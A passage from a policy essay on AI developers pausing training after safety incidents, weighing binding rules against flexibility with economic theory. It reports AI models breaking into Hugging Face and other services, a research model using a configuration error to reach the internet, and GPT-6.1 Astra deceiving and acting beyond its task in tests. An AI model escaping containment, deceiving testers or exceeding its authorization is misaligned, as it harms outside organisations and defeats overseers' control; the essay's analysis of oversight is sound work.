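| RL training of its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and signs of critical cyber capability in Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, attacks on its own systems to test them, and wider monitoring |
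| Its largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| RL training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet in September | 11 days, until 1 October | No internet access, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and actions beyond the assigned task in internal tests | Permanent for that version | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it on 17 November |

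None of these pauses stopped all work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs, although the largest run had restarted. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the September escape.

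The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work and start again. But each lasted only days or weeks, so nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would stop long enough to lose its place to a rival.

Some of the triggers were better warnings than others. Astra's test results and GPT-6.1's behaviour gave warning before release. The Hugging Face attack was a warning only that worse could follow, because the models had already broken into that company's systems and, according to Fortune, four other services.

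The August repairs also didn't prevent the next escape. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the research model reached the internet 23 days later. Before restarting in October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit.

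OpenAI set the terms of each restart and decided for itself when it had met them. It announced the October restart on the 23rd, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. METR and Redwood published their findings the day before the announcement.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the easiest of these decisions to carry out. No customer had used the model, so nobody organised a protest like the one that delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

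Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into forbidden systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases. Yet the next version had trouble with the same kind of restraint. Developers evidently have to repeat their safety tests even for updates that look small.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

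A company that stops only its riskiest work can keep most of its research going, which makes it more willing to stop at all. But it has to know which work is risky. Anthropic's staff presumably didn't expect the misconfigured evaluations to reach real organisations, or they would not have run them.

### Why people don't use their options

Adner and Levinthal's 2004 article, *What Is Not a Real Option*, helps explain why companies often keep a project going after bad news. Unlike a financial option, a project has no fixed expiry date or price that everyone can see, and its managers can change its goal. If a product fails in one market, they can try another, so they never reach a point where the project has clearly failed.

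An AI developer is in a similar position. If a model fails a safety test, the developer can retrain it, add a filter, restrict who may use it or decide that the test was badly designed. Each of these may be sensible, but a developer that always has one more repair to try will never give up. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. That may show the company fixed the problem, but it doesn't show it could give up the whole line of models.

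Safeguards that are easy to reverse are also easy to give up. A company can drop a voluntary pledge by publishing a new version of its policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. This flexibility lets a developer respond to new information, but it just as easily lets a developer give in to more pressure when it has learned nothing new.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to take its threat to fight seriously. Similarly, a developer's promise to hold back will reassure its rivals more if breaking it would hurt the developer.

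Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not protect any houses built there. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams, so people build the houses and the government builds the dams. The government makes the best choice at each moment and still gets a result it didn't want. A law against building there would have prevented this.

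Data centres could pose the same problem as the houses on the flood plain, because a company that has already paid for a data centre needs a much stronger reason to stop. Investors who expect a government to reason the same way will build first and assume that it will be unwilling to stop them later.

### Where to bind and where to stay flexible

A binding rule can also be wrong, and the publishing example shows how to weigh that risk against the risk of weak will. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 3 + 60a to a developer that acts on a fraction a of the bad results. A binding rule would make it act on all of them. But suppose the rule relies on a cruder measure, which catches every dangerous model but also blocks a fraction f of the safe ones. The rule is then worth

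63(1 − f)

and it is better than leaving the developer free to choose when

f < 0.95 × (1 − a)

If the developer would act on only half of the bad results, the rule is better even if it blocks up to 48% of safe models. If the developer would act on nine out of ten, the rule is better only if it blocks fewer than 10%. Binding rules therefore suit decisions that people will be strongly tempted to get wrong. Flexibility is better where nobody has a good measure of the danger and the people in charge are fairly trustworthy.

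Publishing the weights of a highly capable model needs a binding rule, such as approval from someone outside the company, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. So does handing over the last of the research that people still check. Monitoring and security should also be compulsory for as long as a dangerous model exists, since a company can save money by weakening them and may see no harm for months. When engineers can't explain an alarm, they should have to stop the work, and the team that wants to restart it should not approve the restart.

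Flexibility is more useful for the choice of tests, the size of each release stage and the length of a pause. Developers learn about all of these as they go and can correct most mistakes. They also need to be free to restrict or withdraw a model they host without first proving that it is dangerous. The exact level of a danger threshold should be adjustable too, preferably by a regulator, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

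A law can set a duty but leave its scope adjustable. For example, it can require every frontier developer to have an outside audit and let an agency decide each year which models count as frontier models. Legislators can also add an expiry date, so that a bad rule ends unless they renew it. These provisions matter because a binding rule can also remove options. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed it partly because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass substantial rules of its own.

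Some developers want to be legally bound, at least in part. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for changes to SB 53, California's frontier AI law, that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Other developers covered by the law would then also have to pay for monitoring, and OpenAI could not legally turn off its own monitoring when it ran short of computing power.
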